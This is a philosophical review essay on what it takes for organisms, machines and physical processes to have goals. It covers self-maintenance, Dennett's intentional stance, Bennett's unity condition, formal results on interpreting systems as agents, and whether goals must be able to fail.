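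The better reason to deny that hurricanes and candle flames have goals is that they don't regulate themselves. A hurricane that drifts over land loses its supply of warm water and dies out, and nothing in it detects the change or turns it back to sea. A candle comes closer to regulating itself. Its plaited wick curls as it burns, so the tip sticks out into the hottest part of the flame and burns away, which keeps the wick from getting too long and the flame from smoking. This is a correction of sorts, but the flame didn't make the wick and can't replace it, so the candle doesn't meet the condition of closure.

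Together, the two conditions exclude thermostats, which regulate but don't produce their own parts, and hurricanes, which sustain themselves but don't regulate. There is some independent reason to combine the conditions, though a critic might suspect that philosophers chose the pair because it gives the expected list. Nothing can go better or worse for a self-maintaining system while it lasts unless it also regulates, and what a regulator protects need not be its own unless it also maintains itself.

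It is still unclear how many simple chemical processes would count as having goals under these theories. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) objects to a group of them that non-living processes such as autocatalysis, in which a reaction's product speeds up the same reaction, also fit their definitions. Requiring regulation excludes a single reaction in a flask. That requirement will be harder to apply to the long series of intermediate stages that probably led from chemistry to the first cells, and defenders may have to accept that there was no first thing with a goal.

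### The organisational challenge to field theory

In Babcock and McShea's field theory, a surrounding structure, or field, directs each goal-directed thing. García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that the theory counts too many physical processes as having ends because it ignores a difference between two kinds of one-way change. "Terminal" processes run down towards equilibrium, as hot iron does when it cools. "Targeted" processes use the same physical tendencies to stay away from equilibrium. A turtle's cells release the energy in sugar, as a fire would, but in steps that rebuild the turtle. Living things also generate some of the guidance they follow, so they are directed towards themselves as well as towards outside fields.

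Babcock and McShea already accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed to a minimal degree, so they would not see its inclusion as an objection to their theory. They also allow fields inside an organism, such as the electrical pattern inside the worm in their flatworm example. But the worm produces and maintains that pattern, whereas the ball doesn't produce the bowl. A theory that treats both cases as guidance by a field leaves out this difference, which matters for deciding whose goal it is.

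The distinction also needs more work. A hurricane uses a flow of heat to maintain an ordered pattern far from equilibrium, so it seems to be targeted too, unless something like regulation rules it out. García-Valdecasas suggests that field theory could adopt the distinction, and the two approaches seem compatible on many points, since an animal can use an outside field to reach a goal of its own.

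### Starting, adjusting and ending an action

Survival is a general goal, but most of what animals and people pursue is more specific. Barandiaran and Rama try to connect the two by applying the idea of self-maintenance to behaviour. Each time an animal performs a habit, it strengthens the nerves and muscles that the habit relies on. They say a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. But an animal's many habits support and interfere with one another, and together they form an identity that the animal can preserve or lose.

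Particular goals branch out beneath this general one. In their example, a party guest wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. There is none in the refrigerator or the pantry, so the guest tries a shop and then a café. When one means fails, the guest needs another means to the same goal. If every means fails, the goal fails too, and the guest has to find another way to achieve whatever the drink was for, such as feeling at ease among friends.

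Many scientists model a goal as an attractor, a state that a system tends to move towards from a range of starting points. Barandiaran and Rama accept part of this but argue that being an attractor isn't enough to make a state a goal. Like any view that identifies a goal with the state a thing reaches, the attractor view would make failure impossible. It would also make dying every animal's main goal. Goals also disappear once an animal has satisfied them, whereas the bottom of a bowl is still an attractor after a ball has settled there. Barandiaran and Rama propose that goals are temporary attractors, and that behaviour counts as directed at one only if it meets requirements at three stages.

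A goal-directed behavior must *start* in relation to the goal. Someone who finds a 50-euro note on the street was not walking there to find it, but they do bend down to pick it up.

While it continues, it must be open to *adjustment*, which amounts to the familiar persistence and plasticity.

The activity must also end in the right way. An agent that succeeds moves on to something else, and if it carries on regardless, that is a sign that it had no goal. An agent that fails tries again with some change, tries another method, or gives up and turns to something that makes sense given the failure. A soldier in shock who keeps pulling the trigger of an empty gun is doing none of these things, but somebody who knocks on a door five times may be doing one of them, since knocking often takes several attempts.

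The requirement about endings is the most useful addition. A marble that sticks halfway down the bowl does nothing further, and the same may be true of a machine that stops and records an error. But engineers could surely build a machine that tried a second method and then moved on to its next task. That machine would meet the listed requirements, but Barandiaran and Rama would still deny that it had purposes of its own, because its failures don't threaten any identity that it has to maintain.

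### An infant's mistake

Their test case is an error that the psychologist Jean Piaget described. An experimenter hides a toy at place A while an infant of 8 to 12 months watches, and the infant finds it. After at least three such trials, the experimenter hides the toy at place B, again in full view. A few seconds later the infant searches at A.

Barandiaran and Rama argue that this is the infant's own error, and not just a failure to do what the experimenter hoped. If someone moves the box while the infant is heading for it, the infant changes course. Infants look at the adults more after a search fails, which suggests that they expected to find the toy. The error typically lasts five to seven trials before the infant corrects it. Some experimenters also told Barandiaran and Rama that infants occasionally go straight from A to B after finding nothing, although hardly anyone has published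 on what happens at that moment.

They explain the error as a conflict between two memories. A motor memory from the earlier trials draws the infant to A, while a short-term memory of the toy draws it to B. Several findings fit this explanation. The error becomes more robust the more often the infant has searched at A. Infants make few such errors when they only have to look at the right place. They also do better if they sit for the A trials and stand for the B trials, perhaps because the new posture disrupts the old movement.

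Barandiaran and Rama go further and describe this as a clash between the habit's goal of repeating itself and the infant's goal of reaching the toy. The evidence for two pulls is good, but it doesn't show that both are goals. A habit that repeats itself regardless of outcome is what they call blind repetition, which by their own requirements is not directed at a goal. It seems simpler to say that the infant has one goal, reaching the toy, and a habit that gets in the way. A wish to please the adult would be a real second goal, but they mention it only as a possible influence.

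### Behaviour that does not serve survival

If goals come from self-maintenance, it isn't obvious why missing the toy should count as a failure, since the infant will be fine without it. Other behaviour harms the animal. Swimming upstream to spawn is one of the clearest cases of pursuing a goal, yet most Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because its barbed sting tears out of its body. People run into burning houses to save children. A torpedo is also destroyed when it succeeds, but that doesn't prove it gets nothing out of succeeding, since the salmon's success usually ends in death too.

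Defenders can look for a larger system that the behaviour maintains. A cell infected by a virus may dismantle itself, which helps to keep the body alive, and the bee's death may likewise help to maintain its colony. But the goal then seems to belong to the body or the colony, not to the cell or the bee. This answer also doesn't cover the salmon, which is not part of a comparable system. Some philosophers would therefore count reproduction alongside self-maintenance as a source of purpose. That covers the salmon, but it abandons the claim that a thing's goals come from keeping itself in existence, and it brings the theory closer to those based on natural selection.

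For people, defenders can appeal to identity instead of bodily survival. Somebody who left a child in a fire might live on without being the same sort of person. But a person's habits and commitments end with the body, so it is hard to see how dying to save the child would maintain them. People also set out to change who they are, for example by trying to give up a way of life they have come to hate.

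The most defensible reply is that self-maintenance determines which things have goals, but not what those goals are. A salmon can have goals because it has to maintain itself, but once it has goals, pursuing some of them may kill it. This reply fits all of the cases, but it weakens the original argument, in which continued existence was supposed to be the standard by which an organism's activity succeeds or fails. If the standard for the salmon's swim is reaching the stream, and something other than survival sets that standard, we need a new reason to think that only self-maintaining things can have goals.

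Nahas instead holds that agents are things that pursue a way of life, and that an organism's many goals fit together across its whole life cycle. Spawning, for example, is part of a salmon's way of life even though it ends the salmon's life. Nahas builds on an "ecological" account of agency, which treats the goal-directedness of organisms as something biologists can observe. Nahas grants that this approach may not make clear which things it applies to.

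## Goals as useful interpretations

A birdwatcher can predict a good deal about a woodpecker by assuming that it wants grubs and has noticed which trunks hold them. The birdwatcher doesn't need to know how the bird's body maintains itself, how its species evolved or what happens in its brain. Interpretivists hold that to have goals is just to be predictable in this way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version of this view. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) is mainly about beliefs and desires, but a desire that guides what a thing does is a goal in the ordinary sense.

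### Three ways of predicting

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting behaviour, which he calls stances. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works out what a thing will do from its material, the forces acting on it and the laws of nature. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The strategy always works in principle, but the calculations are often too long to carry out.

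Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that a thing has a certain design and will do what it is designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at how it is set, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock is broken, and predicting what a clock full of liquid helium will do requires physics.

The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act reasonably on those beliefs and desires. Suppose a woodpecker has probed a trunk for ten minutes and found nothing. It ought to believe that the trunk is empty and to want food, so it will probably try another trunk.

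Dennett gives rules for deciding which beliefs and desires to attribute to a system. The predictor should assume that the system believes every truth that its experience has made available and that matters to its interests. The second condition is needed because people ignore most of what they could notice. For example, Dennett doesn't usually know the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers in a room, though he could easily count them. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually starts from true ones. Somebody may falsely believe that there is a snake on a barstool because they correctly believe that they seem to see one. The predictor first attributes desires for basic things such as survival, food and comfort, then adds desires for whatever the system believes to be a means to these. Bizarre or harmful desires also need a special explanation.

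Dennett's central claim is that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and voluminously is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". One lucky prediction isn't enough, but we need no further fact about the thing's insides. This reverses the order of explanation in the representation view. For Dennett, we can say that the woodpecker wants grubs before we find a representation of grubs in its brain. Once we find that the strategy works on the woodpecker, we have reason to interpret some of its brain states as representations, because of the part they play in regulating its behaviour.

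### The "ought" in the method

The "ought" in these rules is non-moral, like the "ought" in "you ought to get 12 if you add 5 and 7", which sets a standard that a person's answer may or may not meet. When an astronomer wrongly predicts where a planet will be, the mistake lies in the theory or the measurements, not in the planet. A prediction from the intentional stance can fail either because the predictor was mistaken or because the agent reasoned badly.

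The method requires this standard. Suppose a man walks into heavy rain without an umbrella. He may want to stay dry and believe that the sun is shining, or he may know that it is raining and want to get wet. Either combination explains his walk, as would countless others. To choose between them, we have to assume that he believes roughly what he should, given what he can see and hear, and that he acts sensibly on those beliefs. Rationality is therefore a norm built into the method, not something we discover about people after finding out what they believe and want.

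Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects that people are not ideally rational, and that we constantly need to say so. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich concludes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. An ideally rational agent never gets a sum wrong, so anyone who describes the boy as one can't describe his mistake.

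Desires raise the same problem. Stich imagines a man called Brown who collects spiders. Brown doesn't find them pretty, can't sell them, and dislikes hot weather, but he spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for one species. Finding that spider is plainly his goal, yet it would be odd to say that he *ought* to want it.

In *True Believers*, Dennett says that we should start with perfect rationality and revise downwards as circumstances require. This works for the boy, since we can revise his arithmetic downwards. But we do so using what we know about children, which we couldn't get from any rule about what he ought to believe. Similarly, we learn about Brown's spider by listening to him and watching him pack. The norm of rationality gives us a first guess, which we correct using evidence about how particular people and animals behave.

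Dennett also argues that the first guess is usually good because evolution designed us to believe and want what we ought to. Stich replies that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which can be false. If one food makes an animal ill, the animal may do best to treat all similar food as poisonous, even if most of it is safe. Somebody who assumed that the animal's beliefs were true would wrongly predict that it would eat the safe food, though this doesn't show that the strategy fails with such an animal.

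### Lightning, lecterns and thermostats

The intentional stance works on many things besides people. Trappers use it when they consider what an animal knows and wants to avoid. We can use it to predict that a chess computer won't take a knight if it "knows" that doing so would lose a rook. Dennett recommends that gardeners in places with late spring storms plant apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best, so the way to protect a water pump is to give the lightning a better path that is more obvious.

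The electrician's advice was sound, but few people would say that lightning has goals. Dennett's own example of a lectern makes the problem worse. If we assume that the lectern in a lecture hall is fully rational, believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can predict that it will stay put. This prediction never fails, so if reliable prediction is enough for having a goal, the lectern has one and so does everything else.

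Dennett answers that the strategy doesn't help us predict anything about the lectern that we couldn't already predict. We knew it would stay where it was, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. But with people and animals, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict anything. The same answer excludes the marble, since simple physics already predicts its path.

Dennett starts with a thermostat and asks what changes as a simple device becomes more complicated. He doesn't try to separate things that really have beliefs from things we merely find it useful to treat as if they did, because he thinks the attempt would either never end or end with someone decreeing an answer.

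It is too generous to grant the thermostat even half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, because it has no concept of a room or a boiler. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different parts. At most, the thermostat "believes" that something or other is too low and that it should do something or other about it.

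Now suppose engineers connect the thermostat to more of the world. They give it an eye that recognises people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are. It learns enough geography to work out that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do without being rebuilt. Eventually we can't think of anything it could be regulating except the temperature of a room. At that point, Dennett says, we call its states beliefs about heat and about this room.

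In his view, this is also how we differ from the thermostat. People have so many connections to the world that we could hardly replace a person's surroundings without the person noticing and changing in response. The difference is one of degree, and there is "no magic moment" at which a device begins to have a real representation of the world. But the difference is so great that understanding how a thermostat works helps very little in understanding how a person works.

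On Dennett's account, a device's inner state is about temperature because of the device's connections to the world, not because of the label on its dial. A simple thermostat has too few of these connections to settle what its state is about. The account is less clear about goals. The improved thermostat has several ways to detect that the room is cold and several ways to warm it, but Dennett doesn't say how much of this a thing needs before it makes sense to ascribe a goal to it at all.

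### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes an answer. Bennett agrees with Dennett about most things but thinks Dennett ends up attributing wants and beliefs even to thermostats because he never states when it is legitimate to explain behaviour by them. Chemical explanations apply more widely and can be more precise, so we need a reason not to always prefer them. One possible reason is that we often don't know the chemistry, but this makes talk of goals a stopgap. Another is that we are free to describe things however we like, but then we may describe anything as having goals.

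Bennett's reason is that explaining behaviour by goals can show what many pieces of it have in common when no chemical or mechanical explanation would. Under his *unity condition*, we may explain a thing's behaviour by what it wants and thinks only if doing so brings together episodes that are otherwise unrelated.

Imagine a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. This movement usually gets it food. Because the same kind of stimulus always triggers the same kind of movement, we can describe every case by mentioning only the chemical and the movement. We could also say that the creature wants food and thinks some is near, but mentioning food as a goal would add nothing to the description.

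An animal may get food in many ways. Sometimes a smell prompts it and sometimes a sound, and it may run, swim, climb or kill. No particular smell, sound or pattern of muscle movement is common to all these episodes. But in each situation the animal can do something that will get it food, and its movements do get it food. We can't say what the situations have in common, or what the movements have in common, without mentioning food. For Bennett, this entitles us to say that the animal is after food.

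The description also supports new predictions. Suppose the animal comes across evidence of food that it could reach only by digging, which nobody has ever seen it do. Describing the animal as seeking food gives us a reason to expect it to dig, which a list of its past stimuli and movements does not.

This account would work only for an animal that is never mistaken, so Bennett amends it. The situation only has to be similar, as far as the animal can perceive, to situations in which it could get food, and its movement has to be one that would probably have got it food in those situations. An animal that digs up an empty burrow can therefore still have been after food.

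The unity condition also helps identify *which* goal an animal has. Bennett describes an animal, much like the frog that snaps at pellets, that catches flies but sometimes takes in a fly-sized piece of bark blown past by the wind. The animal may be after flies and sometimes make mistakes, or it may be after anything small and dark, in which case eating the bark is no mistake. Bennett suggests looking at the rest of its behaviour. If it has other ways of catching flies but passes up every other chance to eat bark, it is after flies. This answer is better than the one based on the history of selection, which left several candidates for the goal. If the animal has no other dealings with flies or bark, Bennett thinks there may be no good reason to explain this behaviour by a goal.

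The condition also supplies a rule for counting *kinds* of disturbance, which the idea that goal-directedness comes in degrees lacked. On Bennett's approach, two disturbances are of different kinds only if no single mechanical description covers the response to both. "Water flows downhill" covers the Amazon's response to both fallen trees and silted channels, so the variety of obstacles the river gets round doesn't make it more goal-directed.

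An ordinary thermostat also fails the test, because a single kind of reading always operates a single switch. Bennett grants that it has the basic structure of a goal, since it does whatever it "thinks" will bring about the temperature it "wants". He adds that the test doesn't depend on whether a thing is an animal or an artefact, so Dennett's improved thermostat, with its eye, its ear and its fuel dealers, might begin to pass. The unity condition is a matter of degree, but Bennett points out that some things can still fail to meet it at all.

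The unity condition would exclude several cases that other philosophers accept. A single rule about when to make longer runs explains how *E. coli* moves towards an attractive chemical, and a single rule also explains how a torpedo steers by sound. Anyone who thinks that bacteria have goals because they keep themselves alive, or who defines goals by feedback, will regard the condition as too demanding. Bennett could reply that these things have only a tendency that happens to be useful to the bacterium or to the torpedo's users.

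It is also unclear what counts as a *single* mechanical description. Somebody could write one very long sentence listing every cue a dog responds to and every movement it makes, joined by "or". Bennett needs a reason not to count this as one description. The best reason is probably its length, which grows whenever somebody observes the dog finding food in a new way, while "it is looking for food" stays the same.

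Bennett later noticed a different gap in his own account. An animal's past behaviour might fit the description "seeks food" by coincidence, and then we would have no reason to expect its future behaviour to fit. He says that either evolution or learning could rule out coincidence. An animal may have inherited a whole collection of mechanisms because each helped its ancestors get food, and an animal that learns from experience which movements bring food will keep adding new ones. The woodpecker that formed by accident from scattered molecules has no ancestors, but if it can learn, we have good grounds for predicting that it will keep finding grubs, and so for saying that it wants them.

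### Interpretations that always fit

Dennett and Bennett both assume that some things are easier than others to interpret as having goals. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, tested how far this is true by defining interpretation mathematically. The old disagreement about whether thermostats and guided torpedoes are agents prompted their work, and they see the same disagreement continuing in current disputes about language models.

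They consider any system that, at each time step, receives one of a finite set of inputs and produces one of a finite set of outputs, perhaps partly at random. The system's *policy*, π, specifies how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The policy describes only behaviour observable from outside.

To interpret the system, a theorist imagines a world for it to act in, which McGregor and colleagues call a *teleo-environment*, ε. This world receives the system's outputs and sends it inputs. At each step it may also give a success signal, which the system can't detect. The imagined world represents what the system "believes" about its surroundings, and the success signal represents what it "wants". The imagined world needn't resemble the system's real surroundings, just as a person can act sensibly on false beliefs.

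Let S(π, ε) be the probability that success occurs at least once when a system with policy π acts in ε. Then ε is an acceptable interpretation of the system if

S(π, ε) ≥ S(π′, ε) for every possible policy π′.

In other words, the system is behaving as well as anything could if the world were like that and success were its goal.

Every system has at least one acceptable interpretation. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves this with a "doom" environment in which success never occurs. Every policy has a success probability of 0 there, so every policy is optimal. We can therefore interpret a marble, a lectern or a tossed coin as doing its best to reach a goal that nothing could reach. But this interpretation doesn't predict anything, because any other behaviour would also be optimal.

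We could be stricter and accept an interpretation only if the system's policy is the only best policy for that environment. Someone who knew the interpretation could then work out exactly what the system would do. McGregor and colleagues proved that a system has such an interpretation if and only if it is deterministic, meaning it never acts at random.

A random system can't qualify, because tossing a coin is never the only best policy. Suppose a system tosses a coin to decide whether to go left or right, and going left would succeed with probability 0.3 and going right with probability 0.7. Tossing the coin succeeds with probability 0.5, so always going right is better. If both directions were equally good, always going right would be just as good as tossing the coin.

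To show that every deterministic system does qualify, McGregor and colleagues construct an environment for each one. At each step, the system has a 3/4 chance of success if it has so far followed its policy π exactly. After its first departure from π, success becomes impossible. A system that always follows π fails *n* times in a row with probability (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0, so it is certain to succeed eventually. A system that departs from π with its third action gets only three chances, so its probability of success is 1 − (1/4)³, or 63/64. Any other departure from π also leaves some chance of failure, so π is the single best policy.

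This works for the lectern, which we can interpret as believing that it will lose everything if it ever moves. It also works for a jammed thermostat, and for a marble if we treat its motion as a series of steps. Further behaviour doesn't rule out these silly interpretations. McGregor and colleagues proved that if an interpretation fits a system now, a suitably updated version will still fit after any further inputs and outputs. The update nearly follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, except that the system must act as if it hasn't yet succeeded, because nothing it does after succeeding matters.

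The results change somewhat for systems with limited abilities. For example, a driver may have to leave a motorway at the second exit but be unable to remember whether any exits have gone by. If the driver turns off at each exit with probability *p*, the chance of success is (1 − *p*)*p*, which is greatest when *p* is 1/2. A driver with no memory therefore does best only by acting at random, tossing a fair coin at each exit. The updating rule can also fail when memory is limited. But neither exception separates things with goals from things without them.

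These results are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to recognise goals by checking whether behaviour is consistent with having one, because consistency is far too easy to achieve, at least for outward behaviour. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, had proposed a check of this general kind for a system's inner workings, as an alternative to comparing how well the different stances predict. McGregor and colleagues call their theorem a sort of "no-go theorem", since one might have expected agents' behaviour to have some special feature that an observer could test for.

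The theorem does not refute Dennett, because he requires an interpretation to be useful as well as consistent. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their framework can't rank interpretations as better or more natural. They suspect that a way to rank them may come from studying agents with limited abilities.

Their construction suggests why the silly interpretations are useless. To describe the environment that suits a marble, the theorist has to say what the marble does at every step, because that is what the environment checks for. The theorist must therefore already know the marble's behaviour and learns nothing about it from the interpretation. This is a more exact form of Dennett's complaint about the lectern. By contrast, someone can ascribe the goal of finding grubs to a woodpecker without knowing how it will behave on a trunk it has never visited, and can then predict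 what it will do there. So usefulness can still distinguish the things that have goals, but only if a useful interpretation is one that gives more information about behaviour than someone needs in order to state it. Usefulness in this sense is a matter of degree.

### Patterns and observers

The main objection to interpretivism is that an interpretation may be useful to one observer and useless to another. A householder who knows nothing about switches may find it helpful to think that the thermostat wants the room to be warm, but an engineer who understands the mechanism doesn't need to. It would be absurd to conclude that the thermostat has a goal for the householder and none for the engineer. Yet Dennett invites this conclusion when he argues that the lectern has no goals because *we* already knew what it would do.

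Robert Nozick pressed the objection by imagining Martians who know physics so well that they can predict human behaviour particle by particle. They can work out the stock exchange's closing figure days in advance without thinking of anyone as wanting to buy or sell. They no more need to ascribe goals to us than engineers need to ascribe them to thermostats. If having goals depends on whether observers need to ascribe them, then we have goals only from the point of view of beings as limited as we are.

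Dennett replies that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but not whether it works. He compares it to astrology: if some people's lives could be predicted from their birth dates, that would be a fact about those people even if nobody practiced astrology. As far as we know, there are no such people. But the intentional stance does work on us, and would even if nobody tried it.

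Dennett adds that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they predict every finger movement and every vibration of the vocal cords as a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors. The broker could have placed the order with different movements, or another person could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. Martians who don't realise this have missed a real pattern. In the same way, he says, nobody understands a petrol engine without realising that various spark plugs would fit the same socket and do the same job.

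He then imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. A Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and says that the caller is coming home early with the boss and should pick up some wine. The human listener predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people in it, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating a vast number of physical interactions, including a near collision five miles away. The human's correct prediction would look like magic to the Martian, because the human knew so little.

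A sceptic might say this shows only that the intentional stance is convenient for people who can't do the calculations. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, therefore defines a pattern without mentioning convenience. His example is a picture of 900 black and white dots, in which a program has printed five black bars and then changed some of the dots at random. Transmitting the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. The picture contains a pattern if there is a shorter exact description of it, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

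If nine dots are the wrong colour, it takes about 10 bits to give the position of each, so a description of the bars plus a list of the exceptions is far shorter than 900 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, such a list would be longer than the original, but a more efficient code could still transmit the picture in about 730 bits. If half are wrong, mentioning the bars saves nothing and there is no pattern left. None of this depends on who is looking. Creatures with different eyes might not see the bars, but the shorter description would still exist.

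This definition also gives Dennett a better reason to exclude the lectern. No description of its beliefs and desires is shorter than "it stays where it is", whether or not we already knew what it would do. Since this is true for every observer, the lectern has no goal for anybody.

Dennett's best example is the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of squares that are each either on or off. At each step, a square with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a square with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other square turns off or stays off. Like the Martians, an observer who knows this rule can predict the grid's whole future with certainty. Mathematicians have proved that some arrangement of squares would work as a general-purpose computer, which could be programmed to play chess. By one estimate, a version that could also copy itself would take up about ten trillion squares.

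Someone who realised that the grid was playing chess could predict its next move by working out what a good move would be. Someone who used only the rule would have to follow trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of steps. The two predictions would usually agree, but the first would sometimes be wrong because the program might play badly. The example is a good reply to Nozick because the shorter description exists even though the observer already knows all the physics.

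But the definition makes patterns very common. The path of a marble in a bowl also has a description much shorter than a list of its positions, so a real pattern isn't enough for a goal. The short description must also mention goals and do better than a physical description of similar length. A description of the marble in terms of goals fails this test, because one that uses the law of gravity and the shape of the bowl is also brief and is more accurate. The result of this comparison is independent of what anybody knows, but it depends on how much inaccuracy we accept in exchange for brevity, which Dennett thinks can reasonably vary with our purposes.

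The same trade-off can make two interpretations of one person equally good. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones each have a scheme for predicting what a woman called Ella will do. The schemes attribute mostly the same beliefs and desires to her, but they sometimes lead to different predictions, even about momentous decisions. When the predictions differ, each scheme is right about as often as the other, and each man treats his own failures as noise. Dennett holds that both have found a real pattern and that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described what Ella really wants, in which case the choice is up to the observer.

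So Dennett can say that Ella has goals regardless of who is observing her, but not that there is always one correct answer about what they are. Most people would insist on an answer in the case of Scheffler's dog, which paws at the door of its cave. Bennett agrees with Dennett that if no evidence could settle which of two beliefs an animal has, there is no fact about which it has. If nothing the dog does or would do favours getting out over catching a rat, Dennett and Bennett would presumably say that there is no fact about which of these is its goal.

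Dennett thinks this kind of indeterminacy hardly matters in practice for people. He borrows a comparison with codebreaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy. A few letters of coded text may have several different solutions, but the longer the text, the less likely that two unrelated solutions will both make sense. The scratches on a cave door are like a very short text. Someone who had lived with the dog for years, and had seen how it behaved around rats, food and closed doors on other days, would have much more evidence to interpret.

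## Must a goal be able to fail?

The dog in the cave failed to get what it was pawing for, whatever that was. A falling stone apparently can't fail, so perhaps a thing has a goal only if some possible outcome would count as its failing. This is the failure condition. It would be a quick way to separate goals from tendencies, but whether it is true depends partly on what failing is.

### Three kinds of failure

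A thing may fail by not reaching its goal, by having a broken part, or by making a mistake, that is, by acting when, where or how it should not. *Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function* (Oderberg, Hill and colleagues, 2024) draws much the same distinctions between mere failures, malfunctions and mistakes. Each can occur without the others.

A healthy mountain goat may pick the best route to pasture and still die in an avalanche before it gets there. Oderberg and colleagues count this as a mere failure, because it happens to the goat and isn't something the goat does.

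A part can also fail without affecting the outcome. If one of a person's kidneys stops working, the other can usually keep the blood in balance, and the person may not notice. The kidney's failure also doesn't mean the person has done anything wrong.

*Biological mistakes* (Oderberg, Hill and colleagues, 2026) defines a mistake as an action that threatens something's correct functioning, meaning that it either damages that functioning or would do so if nothing intervened. A healthy deer that freezes in front of a car has therefore made a mistake, even if the driver brakes and the deer then crosses safely.

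More often, a mistake does stop the animal from reaching its end. A broody hen will sit on a golf ball, apparently for as long as the farmer lets her. She never hatches a chick from it, though no part of her is broken. No healthy hen can tell a golf ball from an egg, so her eyesight isn't defective and she doesn't fall short of any standard for hens. Oderberg and colleagues call her mistake unavoidable, whereas a frog that mistimes its leap at an insect may do better next time.

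Mistakes can be a by-product of working well. A fish that checked every feature of its prey before striking would starve, so it responds to only a few, such as length, colour and shape. This makes it quick enough to feed itself but also lets people catch it with a plastic lure.

### The argument and two tests from physics

The argument for the failure condition is short:

1. A goal sets a standard of success for the thing that has it.
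2. Nothing is a standard for a thing unless something could count as the thing's departing from it.
3. So a thing that could not fail has no goal.

The first premise is hard to deny, since there is a difference between reaching a goal and missing it. The second is plausible too. A sign reading "Drive on the left or don't" would give motorists no instruction, because they would comply whatever they did. In *The Error Condition*, Fix quotes the philosopher Christine Korsgaard as saying that "there is no normativity if you cannot go wrong".

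Light is a good test of whether a goal must be able to fail. When light passes from air into water, it bends at the surface, and the bent path takes less time than a straight line would. In the seventeenth century, Pierre de Fermat proposed that light always takes the quickest path, which makes it sound as if light were trying to arrive as soon as possible.

Light doesn't always take the quickest path. Suppose a round room has a mirrored wall and a radius of 10 metres. A lamp and a camera each stand 6 metres from the centre, on opposite sides. Some of the lamp's light reaches the camera by bouncing off the wall at the point halfway round between them, a trip of 23.3 metres. Bouncing 30 degrees further round would shorten the trip to 22.7 metres, with legs of 14 and 8.7 metres, but light doesn't take that route.

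Physicists reworded the principle instead of concluding that light sometimes makes mistakes. They now say that light takes paths of *stationary* time, meaning that a small change in the path makes almost no difference to how long the trip takes. In the round room, moving the bounce 17 centimetres along the wall shortens the trip by less than a millimetre. If light broke the new principle, physicists would revise it again. Similarly, if a released stone floated upwards, they would look for a hidden force or correct the law of gravity.

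Fix treats this as the difference between laws of nature and norms. If fruit falls too fast, somebody has stated the law of gravity wrongly, but American traffic law isn't false just because a motorist in America drives on the left.

A goal is like a shopping list, while a law of nature is like the record kept by a detective who follows the shopper and writes down what he buys. The example is Elizabeth Anscombe's, and Frost (2012) discusses it in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record.

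So light and the stone have no standard to meet in these respects, as the argument implies. But the argument shows only that an outcome isn't a thing's goal if the thing could not fail to bring it about. A released stone may land on a ledge and never reach the ground, and fog may stop light before it reaches the far wall. So the argument doesn't rule out that reaching the ground is the stone's goal.

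### Perfect performers

The word "could" in the second premise has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, some conceivable act would violate the standard, whether or not the thing is able to do it. On the strong reading, the thing itself must be able to violate the standard. Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, drew this distinction for the principles that govern human action. According to Fix, he called the weak reading "logical" and the strong one "imperatival". The distinction applies equally well to goals.

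A bookkeeper who has become so good at addition that she can no longer get a sum wrong still satisfies the weak reading, because 115 would be a wrong answer to 68 + 57 even though she would never give it. But she doesn't satisfy the strong reading, which implies that she isn't aiming at the right total. This is hard to believe, because she had that goal while she was learning, and it would be odd if she lost it when her training was complete.

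Lavin rejected the strong reading partly because it seems to rule out such perfection. According to Fix, Lavin also argued that if being able to act consisted as much in violating a principle as in following it, being an agent would not commit anyone to following it.

Fix nevertheless defends a version of the strong reading. He argues that going wrong is a liability that comes with the ability to go right, not a second ability. He quotes Gilbert Ryle, who said that being able to spell is a competence, whereas being able to misspell is only a liability that comes with it. Similarly, anyone who can walk can trip, but tripping happens to walkers and is not another thing they know how to do. On Fix's view, an agent is therefore committed to getting things right, even though it may get them wrong.

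He also argues that even a perfect human agent can fail. Somebody may build a sandcastle with complete skill, further up the beach than the sea has ever reached, and still fail because an unknown underwater volcano sends a wave that destroys it before it is finished.

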